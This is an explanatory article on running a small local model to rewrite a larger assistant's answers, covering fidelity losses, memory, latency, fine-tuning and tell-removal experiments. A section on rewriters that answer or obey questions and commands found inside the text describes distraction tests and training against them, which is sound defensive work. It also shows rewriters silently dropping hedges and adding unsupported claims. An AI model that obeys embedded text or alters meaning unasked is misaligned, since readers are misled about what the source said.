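# Running a Small Local Model to Rewrite a Larger Model's Output

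## What is a rewriting step, and why do people add one?

In a rewriting step, a second, much smaller AI model changes a large AI assistant's text before anyone reads it. The *larger model* writes the original answer, called the *raw output*, usually on a company's servers. The small model, called the *rewriter*, often runs on the reader's own laptop. It turns the raw output into the *displayed text*, which is the only text the reader sees. The two models together form a *pipeline*. A *filter*, which is simpler than a rewriter, is a model or rule that passes or blocks an answer without rewording it.

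Both are language models, which are programs that take in text and compute how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer piece by piece. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, a very long list of numbers set during training. Answering a question does not change the weights, so they hold no record of the chat. A conversation feels continuous because the application sends the earlier turns, called the *conversation history*, back to the model with each new message.

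A model's size is usually given as its number of weights, or parameters, and there is no agreed size below which a model counts as small. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters. *WRAVAL* (Benedict, Butler and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, uses the same limit. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building such models into a phone app, sets it nearer 3 billion. The rewriters that people run at home mostly have between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters take up roughly 1 to 16 gigabytes, by the figures in *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026). Phones and laptops increasingly have chips designed to run such models, as *Agentic Large Language Models*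 (2026) points out. "Local" means only that the model runs on the user's own machine.

A model of this size is a poor substitute for the assistant whose text it edits. Benedict and colleagues report that small models score a third to a quarter as high as large models on reasoning tests, but argue that those tests don't show how well small models change the tone of a text. Small models also fail in odd ways. According to *Less Is More*, a small model asked for JSON, a rigid format that other programs can read, may translate the labels into another language or stop in the middle of a word.

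An ordinary small chat model asked to correct a sentence may answer it instead. Given "who is you", for example, it may introduce itself, and the introduction then replaces what the user wrote. The developer of *stark-1.7b*, a rewriting model for Macs hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, trained it to avoid this and reports that it reworded all 16 test inputs without answering any of them.

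### The pipeline as a formula

Let x stand for the question together with any conversation history, y for a raw output and z for a displayed text. Then

$$P_{\text{pipeline}}(z \mid x) = \sum_{y} P_{\text{rewriter}}(z \mid y, x)\; P_{\text{larger}}(y \mid x)$$

The chance that the reader gets z for question x is a sum over every raw output y that the larger model might write. Each term is the chance that the larger model writes y multiplied by the chance that the rewriter turns y into z. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for a small model that corrects answers.

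Suppose someone asks whether two medicines can be taken together. The larger model writes "usually safe" 90% of the time and "safe" 10% of the time. The rewriter always keeps "safe", but it shortens "usually safe" to "safe" 20% of the time. The reader then sees "safe" with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, nearly three times as often as the larger model writes it.

The factor P_larger(y | x) does not include the rewriter, so using a different rewriter changes the text the reader sees but not the nine-in-ten and one-in-ten probabilities. The rewriter can affect the larger model only through x. If the application stores the displayed text in the conversation history in place of the raw output, that text becomes part of the input for the larger model's next answer.

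Many rewriters never receive x. The ones Chakravorty (2026) trained for *Small Is Enough* take only a paragraph as input, so their factor is P_rewriter(z | y). Nothing in that input shows whether a phrase is what the user asked about.

### How much the step may alter

The main difference between one rewriting step and another is how far z may stray from y. It is useful to separate four operations.

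A filter either passes the larger model's output unchanged or replaces it with a notice, so the larger model wrote every sentence of any answer that gets through.

Small edits change only a few words, such as a misspelling, a wrong figure or a stock phrase. The "typos" setting of stark-1.7b corrects spelling and does not rephrase. Machine translation is a close parallel, because there too one model corrects another's text. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) describes such a setup for translations from English into Sinhala. The first prompt is used only to check whether the translation needs any change. The editing prompt then includes an instruction to return a correct translation unchanged, along with five sample corrections, of which two are plain copies, two are minor edits and one is a major edit. The copies are included because a model shown only corrections has no example of leaving a text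 unchanged, and so tends towards *over-correction*, which means changing an answer that needed no change.

A paraphrase may replace every sentence as long as it keeps the meaning. Google's Chrome browser offers this kind of rewriting through Chrome for Developers' *Rewriter API*, which lets a web page run a model that the browser downloads. The page can request a more formal or more casual tone, and a longer or shorter text. Requesting a shorter text can change the meaning somewhat, because it allows the model to leave something out.

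The loosest operation is writing a new text, using the raw output as a draft. In *PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), software on the user's device first looks for names and other sensitive details and judges how risky the question is. If the risk is moderate, it replaces those details with randomly chosen substitutes. The larger model receives the altered question and returns only a short structured sketch of an answer. A small local model, which still has the original question, then writes the full reply, taking much of the substance from the sketch.

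A rewriting operation may not do what its name suggests. The "expand" setting of stark-1.7b is supposed to lengthen a note while "inventing nothing", but in the developer's own demonstration, it takes the input "the meeting is tuesday" and adds a client team attending in person and an offer to join by Zoom.

### Reasons for adding it

Many people dislike the way assistants write. Readers have learned to spot *AI tells*, the words and constructions they associate with machine-written text. Wikipedia's editors maintain a guide to these tells, which the AI company Nous Research has turned into a set of editing instructions called *Humanizer*. Some users prefer a dedicated model. *prose-rewriter-4b-v1.6* (2026), which Featherless hosts for a developer called chartreuse-verte, has 4 billion parameters and is designed only to make text from large models sound more human. It works on one paragraph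 of English at a time, preferably fiction, and does best with 15 to 70 words. It may make things up if the paragraph has fewer than 15.

Making a text sound like oneself is a different goal from making it sound less like a machine. Chakravorty extracted 487 paragraphs from about 36 scientific papers by one researcher and had three small models paraphrase each one, which produced 1,461 pairs of machine versions and originals. Chakravorty used most of the pairs to *fine-tune* models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which means training existing models further on a single task, in this case turning the machine version back into the original. The training ran on one laptop and changed only a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of weights added to a model to specialise it while its original weights stay fixed. The rewriters removed signs of AI writing more reliably than they recovered the researcher's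 voice. A classifier trained to separate the originals from the machine versions put their output close to fifty-fifty between the two.

Rewriting steps designed to protect privacy are more elaborate. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), a local model with 8 billion parameters turned the user's question into a new prompt with as few private details as possible. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered that prompt, and the local model combined the reply with the original question to write the final text. The pipeline maintained the quality of the original ChatGPT answers on 85.5% of questions, while leaking 7.5% of the private details to the remote model. The 85.5% figure is rough, because a third model judged quality and human raters agreed with it on only 65 to 71% of the pairs they checked. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) still treats PAPILLON as a strong baseline, but observes that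 a local model could be more selective about which questions it sends out.

The pipeline formula needs adjusting for PAPILLON, where the local model runs both before and after the larger one. The larger model answers an edited prompt x′ instead of x, so the second factor becomes P_larger(y | x′), and the local model influences the larger model's answer through x′. In other setups, a local model edits only the prompt. Tom's Guide's *Tired of burning through expensive ChatGPT usage limits* describes users whose local model asks them questions about a task before ChatGPT receives it. Another example is the 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released for masking names and account numbers.

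Sometimes the reader is another program that needs a fixed format. In *SLOT*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to turn any assistant's free text into JSON that follows a given template. They work at Amazon Web Services, and they argue that a company offering dozens of models cannot retrain each one to produce output in the right format, but can put one converter behind all of them. Their 7-billion-parameter model matched the template in 98.2% of test cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, matched it in 74.7% with a prompt alone, although most of that shortfall came from one of the five data sets, on which it scored 11.8%.

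People also add a rewriting step for safety. Aligner rewrites harmful or unhelpful answers to improve them, while a filter can withhold such answers instead. Companies sometimes add a similar step on their own servers, for instance to show users a summary instead of a model's hidden reasoning.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Should I move my £8,000 emergency savings into the Larkfield Bond Fund?" The fund and the answer are invented. The raw output has five sentences, including a number, a hedge, a warning and a quotation. A local rewriter then paraphrases it to make it sound less like a machine wrote it.

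| | Raw output | Displayed text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It's worth noting that the Larkfield Bond Fund returned 4.2% after fees last year. | The Larkfield Bond Fund made about 4% last year. | Stock opening gone. Number rounded, "after fees" lost. |
| 2 | Over the next five years it may do better than a savings account, though that is far from certain. | Over five years it should beat a savings account. | Hedge gone. A possibility has become a forecast. |
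| 3 | Do not put in money that you could need within twelve months, because you might have to sell at a loss. | It's best not to put in money you'll need soon. | Warning softened. Time limit and reason gone. |
| 4 | From the fund's leaflet: "Withdrawals may be suspended for up to 30 days." | Getting your money out can take up to 30 days. | Quotation and its source gone. A suspension now looks like ordinary processing time. |
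| 5 | Ultimately, a savings account remains the more robust home for an emergency fund. | For emergencies, a savings account is still the better place. | Wording only. |
| + | (nothing) | You can always move the money later. | Added. |

The displayed text is shorter and plainer, and its verdict is the same, but it is lower in *fidelity*, the degree to which the displayed text says what the raw output said, with nothing added, lost or altered. Rounding 4.2% to "about 4%" would bother few people, and dropping "after fees" matters mainly to someone comparing funds. Sentence 2 is worse because it gives a forecast that the larger model declined to make. The last line is an *unsupported sentence*, one that states something the raw output did not. It is also hard to reconcile with the possible 30-day suspension, which the rewriter had just made vague.

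A rewriter restricted to small edits would have deleted "It's worth noting that" and "Ultimately", and perhaps replaced "robust" with "safe". It would have kept all five claims and the rather stiff rhythm that made the user want a rewriter. A filter would have either passed or blocked the whole answer. Writing a new answer from scratch could have produced anything from two lines to a full letter, with or without sentence 3.

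Real rewriters make this kind of change. Chakravorty tested two of them on a passage about morning coffee that was deliberately filled with signs of AI writing. The rewriter with 7 billion parameters did roughly what a user would hope, and its version opened with "Many people start their day with a cup of coffee." The one with 0.5 billion dropped the remarks on brewing methods and social custom. The original also said that some people prefer "a simple black brew", which the smaller model changed to say that some prefer strong coffee and others weak. The developer of Hugging Face's *re-write-assist-gguf*, a local model of 1.7 billion parameters for revising people's own essays, warns that it can "omit, soften, or alter a claim" and tells users to compare every rewrite with its source. Users of a pipeline can do this only if the software keeps the raw output.

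## How is a rewriter run on one's own machine?

*claudish-to-english*, a free add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does keep the raw output. According to the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, "Claudish" is a nickname for the agent's compressed style, which relies on expressions like "load-bearing" and "gated on". The add-on sends each of Claude's messages to a second model, by default one on the user's own machine, to be rewritten in plain language. The rewrite appears only on the screen, and the saved conversation keeps Claude's wording.

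### From raw output to displayed text

Claude's text arrives in fragments as Claude writes it. The add-on stores the fragments in a temporary file and calls the rewriter once, after the last fragment arrives. It skips any message with fewer than 200 characters of prose.

Other tools rewrite one piece of the text at a time. The application that accompanies re-write-assist-gguf, the essay model hosted by Hugging Face, splits an essay into paragraphs and gives the model earlier text as context. *AI Rewrite*, an add-on for the note-taking program Obsidian, works on a single line or selection, because correcting one line is easy for a small model. A model given only one piece may introduce inconsistencies with the rest. For example, it may replace a term in the fourth paragraph with a synonym, even though the first paragraph defines that term.

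Code, numbers, names, quotations and links should come through the rewrite unchanged. The simplest way to protect them is to instruct the model to leave them alone. *avoid ai writing*, a set of editing rules for AI agents, forbids changes to quoted material, code blocks and tables, and has the agent report problems there instead. But a small model may ignore an instruction, so it is safer to have ordinary software remove the protected text before the rewrite and put it back afterwards. When claudish-to-english rewrites a file, it removes and restores the block of settings at the top in this way, but it relies on the prompt to protect code.

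To protect part of a sentence, the software needs a placeholder. In the Larkfield example, it could change "4.2%" to NUM1 and the leaflet quotation to QUOTE1, then restore both after the rewrite. The rewriter could no longer round the number, but it could still drop "after fees", because the placeholder protects only the figure. Names are harder to protect, since the software must first recognise them. Grammarly's *One Model to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a prototype spelling and grammar corrector that sometimes changed an unusual spelling of a name to a more common one.

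The next step is to compare the rewrite with the original. Simple code can check that every placeholder is still there, that the length is plausible and that no phrase repeats endlessly. Checking the meaning takes another model, one trained for natural language inference (NLI), which means estimating whether one text follows from another. If the rewrite doesn't follow from the original, the rewriter has probably added or changed something. It helps to run the check in the other direction too, because something is probably missing if the original doesn't follow from the rewrite.

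*Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting* (2024) combined such checks into a reward for training a small model:

$$R = \sigma_1\,\text{NLI} + \sigma_2\,\text{NLI}_{\text{reversed}} + \sigma_3\,\text{length ratio} + \sigma_4\,\text{edit ratio} + \sigma_5\,\text{repetition}$$

The edit ratio is the share of the text that the model changed, and the repetition term penalizes loops. Both NLI directions had a weight of 1 for paraphrases, but the reversed direction had a weight of only 0.4 for shortening, because a shorter text usually leaves something out. A pipeline could compute the same scores after every rewrite and reject rewrites that score low.

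When a check fails, the safe choice is to show the larger model's raw output. The add-on claudish-to-english does this if the local model is missing, takes longer than 45 seconds or reaches its length limit before finishing. These checks catch only technical failures, so a complete, fluent rewrite with a wrong number would pass, even though the developer promises that the add-on "can never swallow or corrupt an answer".

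The default display makes up for some of this by showing the original as usual, with the plain version underneath. A second mode shows only the rewrite, and the user can run a command to see the original of the latest message.

### How much memory it needs

Most of the memory goes to the weights, and the arithmetic is short:

$$\text{bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

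A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 GB at 16 bits per weight. *Quantisation*, which means storing weights with fewer bits, can reduce this to about 2.5 GB at 4.93 bits per weight, the average in the re-write-assist-gguf file. That file's model has 1.7 billion parameters, and its actual size of 1.05 GB matches the formula. The 3-billion-parameter model in Fluister's *Cleanup*, which tidies dictated text, takes up 2.0 GB, slightly more than the formula gives because the "3B" in its name is rounded down.

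The default model in claudish-to-english is a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, well over the usual limit for a small model. It takes about 17 GB, which is more than many laptops can hold, and the developer tells users to pick a model that fits.

The text being processed also takes up memory. In the 2024 study, the phone model used 1.6 GB in total at 8 bits per weight and 0.9 GB at 4 bits. Halving the bits saved 0.7 GB, so at 8 bits the weights took about 1.4 GB and everything else took about 0.2 GB.

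Storing a model's weights less precisely, known as quantisation, can make the model worse, but moderate quantisation seems to do little harm to rewriting. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Microsoft model of 3.3 billion parameters and then quantised it. Quantising it changed its average score by no more than 0.06 on any of five 5-point scales. *bitvoice-dictation*, by the developer dhanr4j, offers small models that clean up dictated text, including one stored at roughly 3 bits per weight that takes up 234 MB. At 2 bits, however, a 0.6-billion-parameter model stopped working properly, and the others got worse.

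Several rewriters can share one model. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) uses a single model of 0.6 billion parameters for all tasks and adds a file of about 23 MB for each one. A smaller version runs in a web browser, with a 134 MB model and about 5 MB for each task, according to ProgramAsWeights' *Browser Inference*.

### How long the reader waits

A model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the delay is roughly the length of the rewrite divided by the model's speed. The table shows how long three models would take to rewrite a 400-token answer, which is about 300 English words, or only an 80-token first paragraph, assuming each rewrite is as long as the original. It leaves out the time to read the input, which added less than half a second for 400 tokens on the phone.

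| Rewriter | Tokens per second | Whole answer | First paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model on a Samsung S23, in *Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting* | 29 | 14 s | 2.8 s |
| Gemma 4 26B on a Mac, in *claudish-to-english* | 60 | 6.7 s | 1.3 s |
| 1-billion-parameter prototype on an M2 Mac, from Grammarly | 210 | 1.9 s | 0.4 s |

The reader also has to wait for the larger model. Suppose it writes a 400-token answer in five equal paragraphs at 80 tokens per second, which takes 5 seconds. A rewriter running at 60 tokens per second then needs another 6.7 seconds, so the reader looks at an empty screen for 11.7 seconds. If the rewriter starts as soon as the first paragraph is complete, the reader gets that paragraph after 2.3 seconds and the last one after 7.7.

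Both are slow for someone used to *streaming*, where words appear as the larger model produces them. The rewriter could also stream its words, but the reader would then see them before the software had compared them with the original. Showing the larger model's output first avoids the wait, but the reader then sees the unwanted style.

A careful comparison can take longer than the rewrite. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) timed a system for correcting translations in which one large remote model lists the errors and another fixes them. Diagnosis took a median of 7.8 seconds per segment, and repair took 3.1. According to the paper, this may be too slow for conversation. Hidden reasoning also adds delay, so claudish-to-english turns it off in its local model.

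### Prompting, fine-tuning or fixed rules

The quickest way to get a rewriter is to prompt a general-purpose small model. *ovos-ollama-dialog-transformer-plugin* does this for a voice assistant. By default, it prompts the model to give the reply in 30 words or less, as if spoken by a sarcastic AI. The default model is the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which the developer warns "has a difficult time following instructions".

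A longer prompt may not help. Tadimeti and colleagues found that detailed instructions and many examples, which work well on large models, made Phi Silica considerably worse. Before fine-tuning, the model also changed meanings. It turned a company's "obligations" into "debts", and "A.A." into "Al-Anon", a separate organisation for the families of alcoholics.

Fine-tuning reduced such errors. The team had GPT-5-Chat rewrite about 93,000 pieces of text from public slide decks, then trained Phi Silica on the pairs. Phi Silica's score for avoiding made-up content rose from 4.27 to 4.76 out of 5, and the share of its rewrites judged better than GPT-5-Chat's rose from 22% to 30%. However, GPT-5-Chat was also the judge, so a model trained to imitate it had an advantage. One rewrite that the paper presents as an improvement turns "Interchangeable, Not Interchangeable, New for Old, Old for New" into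 "Exchangeable, Incompatible, Replacement, Upgrade", but parts that are not interchangeable may still be compatible.

Fine-tuning used to require a data set and some expertise. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) reduced the work to writing a description of the task. Larger models invent examples that fit the description, and the system trains a LoRA adapter for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 on those examples. This takes about a minute on a server, after which the rewriter can run locally. On a set of difficult text tasks, the method got 83.6% right, while a faster method that predicts the adapter without this training got 22.4%.

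Deng and colleagues used it to build a translator between Claudish and plain English, with one adapter for each direction. The web version completed 100,747 translations between August 22 and September 2, 2026. This volume of use is good evidence of interest, but the paper gives no accuracy figure. The translator's training examples come from a written description of the style, whereas rewriters that imitate one person learn from that person's writing.

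Some tools use fixed rules instead of a language model. The Obsidian add-on in dcadolph's *slop-chop* uses a list to replace signs of AI writing, and users can add words to keep, prefer or avoid. It always gives the same result for the same note. *Slop Guard* (2026) uses rules to find formulaic patterns. Its developer rejected a language model because it would be slow and expensive, would score the same text differently each time, and would be judging the kind of prose it produces.

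Rules also can't respond to a text as if it were a request, but they apply regardless of context. A rule that replaces "robust" with "strong" improves an advertisement but ruins "robust standard errors", a technical term in statistics. A word list also can't repair a badly organised paragraph. A sensible compromise is to use rules for stock phrases and a model only for sentences that need restructuring.

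Gemma 4 is a current choice in late 2026 for machines with enough memory, and Phi Silica is Microsoft's small model for Windows PCs. Many specialised rewriters still use older base models, such as Qwen3 from 2025 or Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 from 2024. For light editing, a model's age and size seem to matter less than its training. dhanr4j's ten published files, with 0.36 to 2 billion parameters, scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on a set of 30 test cases. Four other models, three of them with 3 billion parameters, were unusable after training.

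### When the rewriter answers the text

Small chat models sometimes answer a text instead of editing it because they are trained to answer questions and follow instructions, and they receive the text and the editing instruction in the same stream of tokens.

Most documented cases come from dictation apps, where a small model cleans up a person's speech. In *When rewriting, transcribed dictation, thinks I'm asking it a question* (2026), a user of the app Paraspeech describes dictating a question for Claude Code about which model it was. The app's rewriter, which the user believed to be a Qwen model, replaced the question with "I am Claude". The app's maker called this a limitation of the model and the prompt.

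An instruction may not be enough to stop the model from answering questions. A user of another dictation app, Superwhisper, reports in *Ability to have language model ignore questions* that the model kept answering them despite being told not to. In *mode robust against voice message about chat logs edge cases*, the model made the opposite mistake. The user had dictated a request to review some chat logs, and instead of cleaning up the text, the model explained at length that its instructions did not allow it to answer questions.

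*LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rewriting, proofreading, translating or restyling 2,000 texts that contained a question or task meant to distract them. In the rewriting tests, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters successfully rewrote 43% of maths problems and 5% of multiple-choice reasoning questions. The 70-billion-parameter version successfully rewrote 81% and 22%. Both scored zero on long story summaries followed by a question about the story.

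These models are from 2024, and an assistant's answer usually contains fewer questions than dictated speech. But it may include a draft email containing a request, a list of practice questions or a closing "Would you like me to write the code?", any of which can cause the same failure.

Fine-tuning is the most effective remedy so far. An untrained model might turn a dictated "what is seventeen times twenty three" into "391" instead of punctuating it. dhanr4j's training data pairs commands with neatly punctuated copies of them, so the model learns to edit them. In a test with 300 commands from public collections, an earlier batch of the trained models resisted 89 to 96% of them. Those models also cleaned up 80 to 95% of 200 ordinary sentences faithfully, while an untrained model managed around 30%. Testing on public commands was necessary because a tiny model with 135 million parameters had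 resisted 92% of the developer's own examples but only about 49% of the public ones.

Other developers also train their models not to answer or obey the text they are rewriting. The model card for *speakoflow mini*, another dictation model, lists questions and instructions inside a text as separate categories, with questions to be written down but "never answered" and instructions written down but "never obeyed". The quantised version of the Mac rewriter, described by suraj10620 in *stark-1.7b-gguf*, left 15 of 16 questions as questions but still tried to carry out "summarize this article for me".

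Software can catch many of the remaining failures by comparing the length of the output with that of the source. Hwang and colleagues point out that a rewrite should be about as long as its source, so a single sentence returned for a whole story is almost certainly an answer rather than a rewrite. This check misses answers that are as long as the question, but an NLI check is more likely to catch those.

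The risk also affects whether to show the rewriter the user's question. The question helps the rewriter identify which detail matters most and what "the second option" refers to, so claudish-to-english includes it, with an instruction to use it only as context and never answer or repeat it. The developer gives no figures on how well this works. Leaving the question out removes one thing the model might answer and shortens the input, which suits a small model. The answer alone is probably enough for light edits to one paragraph, but the question helps with shortening because what to cut depends on what the user wanted to know.

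### The 2024 cascade and today's tools

The 2024 study also tried to train a small model to flag its own bad rewrites. The model was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 that rewrote text messages on a phone. A larger model labelled many of its rewrites as good or bad, and the small model learned from those labels to add its own verdict after each rewrite. If the probability it gave to "good" was above a set threshold, the phone used its rewrite. Otherwise, a server model with 175 billion parameters rewrote the message, an arrangement called a *cascade*.

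Five language experts rated 300 examples on a scale from 0 to 2. The small model alone averaged 1.867 and the server model 1.917. With 40% of requests going to the server, the cascade averaged 1.915. The cascade did less well on SARI, an automatic score that compares the words a rewrite adds, keeps and deletes with those in a human rewrite. The small model scored 48.6, the server model 51.1 and the cascade 49.9, about halfway between. With only 15% of requests going to the server, the cascade scored 49.0. The messages averaged about ten words, so the results may not apply to long answers.

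In the pipelines discussed here, the larger model has already written its text, so a rewriter with low confidence in its edit could leave that text unchanged and wouldn't need to call a server. Deciding whether a text needs editing at all is a separate problem.

Local writing tools have since appeared as apps. Grammarly's prototype corrected spelling and grammar on a Mac without an internet connection, and the company announced a trial with a small group of users in April 2025. The Mac app built around suraj10620's model rewrites the text the user selects. Another app uses a 0.6-billion-parameter model, described in NicolaiMTLassen's *Transcrib Cleanup 0.6B*, to clean up live transcripts on an iPhone.

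Some tools also let the user inspect changes. AI Rewrite shows its suggestion in grey below the line until the user accepts or dismisses it, and the application for re-write-assist-gguf has separate views for the original, the changes and the result. These features work well for people editing their own writing, because they know what they meant. Someone reading an assistant's answer often doesn't know what it should contain, so they have to read the raw output too to check the rewrite.

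## What does rewriting do to the style?

Removing AI tells conflicts with matching a person's voice when that person's own habits look like AI tells. Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, complains that people keep recommending fewer em dashes because they make a post look generated. Miranda learned to use them from William Zinsser's *On Writing Well*, long before ChatGPT. A rewriter that deleted every dash would make Miranda's posts look less generated, but it would also remove part of Miranda's voice.

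Removing the telltale signs of AI writing is enough for someone who just wants an assistant's answer to be comfortable to read, but voice matters more to people who will send the text out under their own name.

### One researcher, four rewriters

Chakravorty measured progress towards both aims, using the rewriters trained to turn machine paraphrases of a researcher's paragraphs back into the originals. Software first added signs of machine writing to about half of the paraphrases, for instance by changing "use" to "utilize", and dropped words or swapped letters in about 30%.

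During training, the model received a machine version of a paragraph as input, but only its errors in predicting the researcher's own words changed the LoRA adapter. Training it to also predict the machine version would have taught it the style it was supposed to remove. Chakravorty kept 73 paragraphs for testing, each with three paraphrases, which made 219 test pairs. All versions of a paragraph went into the same set, either training or test, so a rewriter couldn't do well on a test paragraph by memorising the original during training.

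The main result is a composite score between 0 and 1:

$$Q = 0.40A + 0.25C + 0.15T + 0.15\tilde{R} + 0.05\tilde{S}$$

A, for authorship, is the probability a classifier assigns to the researcher having written the text. C measures how close the rewrite's meaning is to that of the machine version, and T measures how close it is to that of the researcher's original. R̃ reflects how many tells from a fixed list the rewrite removed. S̃ reflects any movement towards the researcher's usual sentence length, range of vocabulary and punctuation. Chakravorty set the weights in advance, by judgement.

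In a separate check, five AI models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gave paragraphs a total of 400 ratings on a scale from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely AI). The researcher's originals averaged 3.47, the machine paraphrases 6.85 and the rewrites 5.34, so the rewriters closed a little under half of the gap between the paraphrases and the originals.

| Rewriter's parameters | Composite score | Authorship | Perceived AI-ness (0–10) | Training time |
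|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.694 | 0.52 | 6.24 | 10 min |
| 1.5 billion | 0.691 | 0.52 | 5.80 | 20 min |
| 3 billion | 0.691 | 0.51 | 4.93 | 36 min |
| 7 billion | 0.695 | 0.53 | 4.45 | 68 min |

The composite and authorship figures are for rewriters that always chose the most probable next token. Adding randomness to the choice made little difference, and the composite stayed between 0.689 and 0.695. Chakravorty concludes that small models are enough for this task. That may be right, but there are signs that the score is flat because it barely responds to what the rewriter does.

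A rewriter that returned its input unchanged would score about the same on the composite as the real rewriters. It would gain about 0.018 because C would rise from 0.93 to 1, but lose about 0.019 because it would remove no tells. Editing therefore beats copying only if it raises A or T, and Chakravorty gives neither figure for the unedited paraphrases. S̃ doesn't help distinguish editing from copying either. Its formula combines paragraph length, which averages about 290 words, with punctuation rates below 0.1, so length dominates the result, and the rewriters hardly changed the length.

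The authorship score is meant to measure whether the rewrite restored the researcher's voice. It stayed between 0.51 and 0.53, where 0.5 is undecided. Even a high score would have been ambiguous, because the classifier was trained to separate the researcher's paragraphs from machine paraphrases of them. With no other human author in the training data, a text could score well just by sounding human. Some of the papers also had co-authors, so the voice in them isn't purely the researcher's.

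The evidence on tells is better. In three demonstration passages, the largest rewriter cut the average number of listed tells from 11.7 to 1.0, and the smallest cut it to 2.7. Some of this reduction was to be expected, because the list includes the kinds of words that the software had planted in the training inputs.

The ratings by AI models don't depend on that list, and the larger rewriters did better in them. By the averages in the table, the 7-billion-parameter rewriter closed about 70% of the gap between the machine paraphrases and the originals, and the smallest closed about 18%. But all 400 ratings are of versions of only eight paragraphs, or of new text on the same subjects, and the judges disagreed considerably. Mistral's model gave the human originals 7.67 and paragraphs that an AI had written from scratch 6.00, the reverse of the expected order.

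The experiment covers one researcher's scientific prose, and no human readers rated the results. It didn't compare the trained rewriter with an untrained one, or with one given a few of the researcher's paragraphs as examples in its prompt, so it is unclear how much the personal training contributed. The inputs were also small models' paraphrases of human text. A larger model's own answer would differ from the user's writing in its choice and order of points as well as its wording, and a rewriter that works paragraph by paragraph can do little about the choice and order.

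### Training the writer instead

A developer who controls the model that writes the text can train it to avoid AI writing tics and skip the rewriter. Kannike (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter model on a MacBook Air, as described in *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*. The resulting model, qwen3-4b-deslop, writes its own answers and needs no special prompt.

To measure progress, Kannike wrote a program that counts em dashes, the "it's not X, it's Y" construction, lists of three, words like "delve" and other habits. Each habit has a weight, and the score is the weighted count per 1,000 words. Human writing usually scores under 15. On 40 prompts kept out of the training, the original model averaged 121 and the released one 12.5. Em dashes fell from 20.5 per 1,000 words to none. The released model also answered all 30 questions in a factual quiz correctly, so the training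 doesn't seem to have damaged its general knowledge much.

Kannike built a "teacher" from the best version of the model so far by adding a plain-style prompt and small edits to the weights. The teacher answered 288 prompts, software discarded the answers that failed its checks, and Kannike trained a LoRA adapter to produce the remaining answers without the plain-style prompt. Kannike repeated this for three rounds.

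The model from the second round scored 9.9, better than the one Kannike eventually released, but it wrote badly. Its opinion piece about a company's new software never took a position. When the prompt asked for a blog post about moving to a new city, it described another family and a leak in their home. It also joined sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original model. Kannike traced this to the teacher's prompt, which had recommended joining sentences with "because, so, but, which", and two rounds of imitation had amplified the habit.

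For the third round, Kannike added checks on whether each answer did what the prompt asked, such as stating an opinion early in an opinion piece. The second-round model did this 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the original. The released model did so 80% of the time, while the tell score rose only from 9.9 to 12.5. That rise may be noise, because the released model scored 10.2 in one form and 12.5 in another, a difference Kannike attributes to chance in the choice of words.

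The tell count barely distinguished a usable model from a poor one. The lowest score Kannike measured, 9.5, came from text that had no capital letters and wandered off topic. The count covers only the tells on its list, so training against it rewards any text that avoids them, including text with new bad habits. Kannike says the released model still sounds flat and often invents names and places. No readers have compared its answers with the original's in a blind test.

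Tell counts are also a poor guide to who wrote a text. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) points out that people can perceive human writing as slop, and that not all AI text reads that way. For *Em Dashes, Hyphens and Spotting AI Writing* (2025), Plagiarism Today asked six assistants to each write an article on the same lawsuit. ChatGPT used eight em dashes in 573 words, while Gemini and Meta AI used none. The models are now old and one article each is a tiny sample, but the results show that unedited assistant text can have no em dashes.

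A tell list is still useful for finding sentences that need attention, but it works less well as the only training goal for a writer or a rewriter.

Training the writer avoids the delay of a second model and the risk that it will change the meaning. But it requires access to the weights, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have. *Antislop* (2025) describes a similar training method, along with a way of blocking listed phrases while the model writes. Whenever a listed phrase appears, the software backs up and tries again. Blocking removed every listed pattern, but it also cut the writing speed by 69 to 96%, depending on the length of the list. A model that normally writes 80 tokens per second would then take between 16 seconds and about two minutes to write a 400-token answer, compared with 11.7 seconds in the earlier example with a separate rewriter. Blocking also requires control over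 how the model picks its words, so people who only receive finished text can't use it.

### Does rewriting swap one machine style for another?

Small models have a machine style too. Much of it seems to come from *post-training*, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how models with and without post-training continued the same human-written openings. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written, flagged 9.2% of the continuations from models without post-training and 98.5% of those from models with it. Differences in prompting explain some of this gap, but a large gap remained when both kinds of model received the same prompts.

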